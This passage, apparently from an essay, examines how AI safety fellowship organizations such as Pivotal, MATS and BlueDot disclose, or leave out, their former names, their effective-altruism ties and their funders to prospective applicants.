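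Pivotal did something similar on January 16, 2025, when someone called Tilman, presumably its co-director Tilman Räuker, edited its entries on two forums. The EA Forum's *Pivotal Research* entry gives the organization's former name and mentions "existential threats". The Alignment Forum's *Pivotal Research* entry, for a more technical audience, does neither, but it is only one sentence long, so the omission may not mean much. But Pivotal also told Harvard students that its early 2026 fellowship was its seventh. It had called the 2024 fellowship its fourth, so the count must include three rounds under CHERI's name. Students can learn from the number that the program is well established, which helps Pivotal, but not what it used to be called.

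MATS publishes a list of its donors, which makes it much more open about money than BlueDot, whose applicants have no donor's name to search for. The MATS page doesn't mention SERI or effective altruism. A newcomer who reads "Coefficient Giving" there may not connect it with the movement, but can find the connection with one search.

ERA and Meridian fall somewhere in between, since both have stated their old names on the EA Forum but neither seems to publish a list of donors.

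Organizations commonly mention the old connection to readers who already know about it and often leave it out for everyone else. A skeptic would call this selective disclosure. Organizers could fairly reply that "formerly CHERI" helps a forum reader who remembers CHERI but means nothing to a Harvard student. That is a good reason to leave out former names but a weaker one for leaving out funders, because a student who has never heard of Coefficient Giving is the person who needs to be told who pays for the program.

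The omission matters more when applicants have more at stake. BlueDot's courses are free and take about 30 hours, and a participant who dislikes the readings can leave. Someone who moves to another city for a fellowship or takes a job at one of these organizations risks much more, and has a stronger claim to know who funds the organization and where it came from.

A commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* had faced the same choice at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Because PauseAI includes people who don't share all of effective altruism's principles, the commenter had come to identify less with the movement, but always explained the connection when asked. BlueDot could also explain its connection to applicants, without changing its name, by adding EA Cambridge and its main donors to its history page.
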